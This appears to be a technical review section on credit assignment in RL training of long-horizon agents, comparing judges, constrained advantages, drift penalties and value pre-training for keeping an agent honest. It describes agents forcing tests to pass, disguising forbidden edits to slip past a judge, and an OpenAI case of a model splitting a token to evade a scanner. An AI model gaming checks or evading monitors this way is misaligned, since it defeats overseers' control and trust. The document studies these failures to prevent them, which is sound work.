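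We have found no experiment that compares turn-level with trajectory-level advantages on a value-laden choice while keeping the reward the same. The evidence comes from calculations like these and from experiments that changed the reward, the training data or the order of training.

### When the agent already reports 99% of the time

Reinforcement does little to maintain a habit this strong, but the gradient grows again if the agent starts reporting less often. The gradient is $0.6\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a report, so it rises from 0.006 at $p = 0.99$ to 0.054 at $p = 0.9$ and peaks at 0.15 at $p = 0.5$.

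Updates from other turns can push the agent away from honest reporting through shared parameters. In ordinary coding tasks, for example, persisting until a test passes is often the right choice, but reinforcing it may also make the agent more likely to force a pass at turn 80. If this push has an average strength of 0.054, the agent settles at 90% honest reports. Above 0.15, honest reporting has no stable level and the agent ends up editing nearly every time. When only 1% of tasks involve this choice, the reward's push toward honesty is a hundred times weaker on average, so the threshold falls to 0.0015.

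Finer credit solves only part of this problem. It removes the random updates to routine turns, but persisting has a positive advantage in ordinary tasks, so an accurate turn-level estimator fully reinforces it.

Two experiments measured what happens to safe behaviour when training doesn't reward it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) first had a 9-billion-parameter computer-use agent imitate examples of handling risks. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only task completion. Success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, rose from 49.7% to 54.2%. On OS-BLIND, which places harmless requests in risky settings, the share of attacks the agent avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. This small drop may not be erosion at all, because the measure counts an accidental failure as an avoided attack, so a more capable agent can score lower without being less careful.

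*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) used PPO and GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter search agent, rewarding correct answers to trivia questions, and then tested it on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. PPO raised the share of harmful responses from 27.3% to 36.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 20.0%. This is the closest thing to a comparison of the two estimators, but the GRPO run also had a stronger penalty for drift and an extra regularizer. Neither difference obviously explains why GRPO made the agent safer than it was before training.

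A late violation can also happen simply because the agent no longer uses an instruction it read long ago. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. If forgetting causes a violation at turn 80, training on tasks that test old instructions may help more than a better advantage estimate.

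### A judge that scores the turn

A judge can lower the reward of any turn in which it sees dishonesty or a broken rule:

$$r'_t = r_t - c\,j_t,$$

where $j_t$ is 1 if the judge flags the turn and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose it flags a forbidden edit with probability $h$ and an honest report with probability $f$. With reversed odds, reporting becomes the better choice only if

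$$c\,(h-f) > 0.6.$$

A judge with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ passes this test when $c = 1$. But training also rewards edits that the judge misses. If the agent learns to disguise its edits until the judge catches only 60% of them, the left side falls to 0.55 and editing again increases the agent's expected reward. Raising $c$ restores the margin but also increases the penalties for honest reports that the judge flags by mistake.

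Judging every turn also takes a lot of compute. A judge that rereads the whole history at each of 100 turns processes about 1.5 million generated tokens per episode, not counting tool outputs. Caching can reduce this work.

Zhan and colleagues tested such a judge on search queries. A language model classified each query on a harmful request as safe or unsafe, and the agent earned

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{\,t-1} \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if query } t \text{ was safe}\\ -3.5 & \text{if it was unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

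The final response earned 1 to 4 points for helpfulness if it was safe and −1.5 if it was not. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter agent | Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, final response only | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| PPO, final response and queries | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
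| GRPO, final response and queries | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| PPO, final response only, helpfulness ignored | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PPO, final response and queries, helpfulness ignored | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Scoring the queries reduced harm on all three sets when the final reward also counted helpfulness. Every positive weight that Zhan and colleagues tried for the query score gave a lower harmful rate than a weight of zero, even though the term looks small.

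When the final reward ignored helpfulness, scoring the queries increased harm on two of the three sets. Zhan and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded only for safety learns to refuse and stop searching, while a bonus for safe queries rewards it for searching again. The agent's search rate on StrongREJECT was 19.9% with the bonus and 1.4% without it. The query scores therefore changed the agent's objective, so the gain in the table's second row does not measure the effect of finer credit.

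GRPO did about as well as PPO, even though GRPO gave each episode a single advantage. Episodes had at most three searches, so there was little noise to remove by crediting each turn separately. The formula would need to change for long episodes, because its discount would shrink a penalty on a query at turn 80 to about 0.02% of its original size.

### A separate penalty with its own advantage

A fixed penalty can be too small to outweigh the benefit of breaking a rule. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies, gives this as a reason to set a limit on violations and let the penalty adjust. Let $C$ be 1 if the episode breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be the violation rate that the developer will accept. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply GRPO's formula to rewards and violations separately and then combine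 the results:

$$\hat A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}.$$

The two weights, $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$, sum to 1 and are unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. After each batch, $\lambda_C$ rises if the average violation rate is above $d$ and falls if it is below.

With reversed odds and a 30% edit rate, the penalty outweighs the reward for editing once $\lambda_C$ exceeds 0.36. At an edit rate of 1%, the threshold falls to 0.13, because dividing by the small standard deviation of a rare event magnifies the penalty. The same rescaling let a bonus of 0.01 reinforce the wrong behaviour in MT-GRPO, but here it helps enforce the rule. If we instead subtracted the penalty from the reward before normalizing, its influence would shrink as violations became rare.

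The formula above still spreads the penalty over all 100 turns. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each step its own violation cost and runs GAE on the costs separately. At turn 80, an edit would have a cost advantage of $1 - 0.3 = +0.7$ and a report would have −0.3. If a program can detect the edit immediately, chance events in later turns don't affect these numbers. This version needs a second set of value predictions for the costs.

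The weakness of this approach is that it allows violations up to the acceptable rate $d$. In Girgis and colleagues' gridworld, the agent's violation rates rose towards the 1% limit as training continued, because the penalty weakened whenever the agent was below the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusting weight with a fixed one, but it also enforces its limit only on average and not in each sample.

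A limit on the average violation rate can fail to constrain the agent. If 1% of tasks pose the turn-80 choice and the agent edits the file every time, it violates the rule in 1% of episodes, which a limit of $d = 1\%$ allows. The developer would have to measure the rate only among episodes that reach the choice, or set $d$ to zero.

A simpler alternative multiplies the task reward by zero after any violation. In the reversed case, this makes an edit worth 0 and a report worth 0.2, which is enough to favour honesty. But if every episode in a group breaks some rule, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Girgis and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a driving benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning, 0.612 after training with a multiplied reward, 0.743 with reward and penalty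 combined before normalizing, and 0.774 with separate advantages for reward and violations. They also ran tests on a gridworld and mathematics problems, but not on tool-using agents.

### Starting episodes just before the decision

Training can also begin from saved states in which the agent is about to choose:

$$J_{\text{late}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[V^{\pi_\theta}(s)\big],$$

where $D$ is a collection of such states. An episode that starts at turn 80 has 20 later turns to add noise instead of 99 other turns. In the shared-parameter example, GRPO would need about 65 of these short episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. That is about 1,400 turns of generation, compared with 31,100 for full episodes.

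The saving is larger when the choice is rare. Suppose the choice comes up in 1% of tasks and the agent edits the file in 1% of those. Collecting 16 examples of an edit then takes about 160,000 full episodes, but only about 1,600 episodes that start at the choice.

The main drawback is having to save and restore the agent's whole environment. Starting late also leaves the first 79 turns untrained, even though something in them may have made the edit likely, such as a plan the agent adopted at turn 61 or an instruction it stopped using. The saved states come from an older policy and may stop resembling the situations the current agent gets into. The method also doesn't repair the reward, so if the odds were reversed, it would teach the agent to make the edit, with 23 times less generation.

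The closest data comes from *StepGuard* (2026), which generates pairs of safe and unsafe episodes that are identical up to a risky step. It uses these pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter guard model that checks an agent's actions before they run, but it does not train the agent itself. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the agent on repaired versions of its own failures. It collects new failures after each round to avoid relying on situations that an older policy produced.

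### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

Many training methods already penalize the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a frozen reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two distributions differ. Consider the turn-80 decision alone. If the reference model reports with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ and a report changes the expected reward by $\Delta$ compared with an edit, the best policy satisfies

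$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

When the reward is indifferent, $\Delta = 0$ and any positive $\beta$ pulls the agent back to its original honesty. This makes the penalty a good match for slow erosion. With reversed odds, $\Delta = -0.6$, and a much larger $\beta$ is necessary:

| $\beta$ | Honest reports, if the reference model reports 99% of the time |
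|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.13 | About 50% |
| 0.05 | Less than 0.1% |

Zhan and colleagues used penalty coefficients of 0.01 with PPO and 0.05 with GRPO. These are only roughly comparable with those in the table, because training code may scale rewards and penalties differently. Still, a penalty of ordinary size would probably not preserve an honest habit that lowers the reward.

Computing the penalty requires running the reference model on every generated token. A large $\beta$ also slows the learning of useful skills, because the penalty applies equally to better search commands and to broken rules. A developer could raise $\beta$ only on turns where the agent might break a rule, if a judge or program could identify them. The penalty also preserves the reference model's bad behavior, so if the reference edits the file 30% of the time, the penalty helps keep the agent near that rate.

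### Teaching values before agent training

The drift penalty assumes that the agent had good values to begin with. Some developers may prefer to focus on teaching honesty before reinforcement learning rewards anything else. Kang and colleagues' results support this approach. They trained their agent on 2,740 example episodes, 81 of which showed it refusing a harmful request or stopping because there was no safe way to finish. Without those 81 examples, the agent avoided 13.0% of attacks instead of 66.3%. Most of that gain remained after the later reinforcement learning, which included no reward for safety.

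Their method taught caution in the same desktop environment where the agent later worked, but values learned in conversation may not carry over to tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave two models the same scenarios with and without tools. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only write text. With tools, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones.

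Character training tries to instil a broader set of values. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to prefer responses that fit a written description of the desired character. It then trains each model on text in which the model reflects on its own character. I found no test of character training on long agent tasks, so whether such a character would last to turn 80 is unknown.

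Developers can also keep teaching safety during agent training. Zhan and colleagues mixed safety tasks into training throughout instead of adding them in a second stage, because earlier work had found that safety training after skill training often made the model less useful.

### Judging the whole episode

A judge that sees one turn at a time can miss a violation that the agent spreads over several. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the model's first attempt because the attempt contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them at runtime. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

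Whole-episode scores have also worked as training rewards. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write a checklist for each task, covering the agent's choice of tools, their inputs, its final response and its helpfulness. Programs checked almost every item, and GRPO turned the total into one advantage per episode. This reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Two simpler rewards, also used with GRPO, reduced it to 24.2% and 26.0%. The checklist improved on those rewards by providing better information about the episode, while GRPO assigned credit no more finely. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the risk score was only slightly lower with the checklist (24.8%) than with the simpler rule-based reward (26.4%).

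Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* that a single score often fails to distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that follows a malicious instruction and stops late. Their judge compares complete episodes in pairs, and an episode's reward is its number of wins, with ties counting half. A group of eight episodes needs 28 comparisons. If each episode has 30,000 generated tokens, the judge reads about 1.7 million tokens per group, compared with 12 million for judging every turn.

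After training, the harm score on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks, fell from 0.18 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.06 to 0.09 for Phi-4. Phi-4 also refused fewer harmless tasks, down from 43% to 19%, so it became more useful and somewhat less safe. The method also added an optional safety check to the agent's reasoning and an explicit way to refuse, so the pairwise judge may not account for all of these changes.

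These agents worked in short episodes. Loye and colleagues allowed only four turns, so other turns added little noise to GRPO's estimate for each turn. Over 100 turns, even an accurate score for the whole episode would not identify which turns caused it, and GRPO would still need to separate their effects.

An agent that can reason about its own failures may need less step-level feedback. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model made several attempts at a small safety problem, was told which had been dangerous, and wrote rules for its next attempts. One bit of feedback per episode produced the same final results as feedback that identified the dangerous step, though sometimes one round later. The model improved by reading its own rules, without gradient updates, so the result does not carry over directly to advantage estimation.

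A method can judge the whole episode and still credit individual turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does both for chat models that refuse a harmful request but comply when someone spreads it over several messages. It passes credit for later signs of refusal back to earlier tokens in a safe response. The method had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack, but the paper does not test it on agents that use tools.

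An agent's turn could be blamed by the amount it raises the probability of an eventual violation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. Suppose the probability that private data leaks is 0.1 at the start, 0.3 after the agent opens the customer records, 0.6 after it copies names into the summary and 1 after it sends the message. The three steps would get cost advantages of +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, although a judge might have passed each one on its own. *SafetyDrift* estimates such probabilities from the data the agent has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It uses them to warn of violations in advance, but they could also serve as a critic for the cost.
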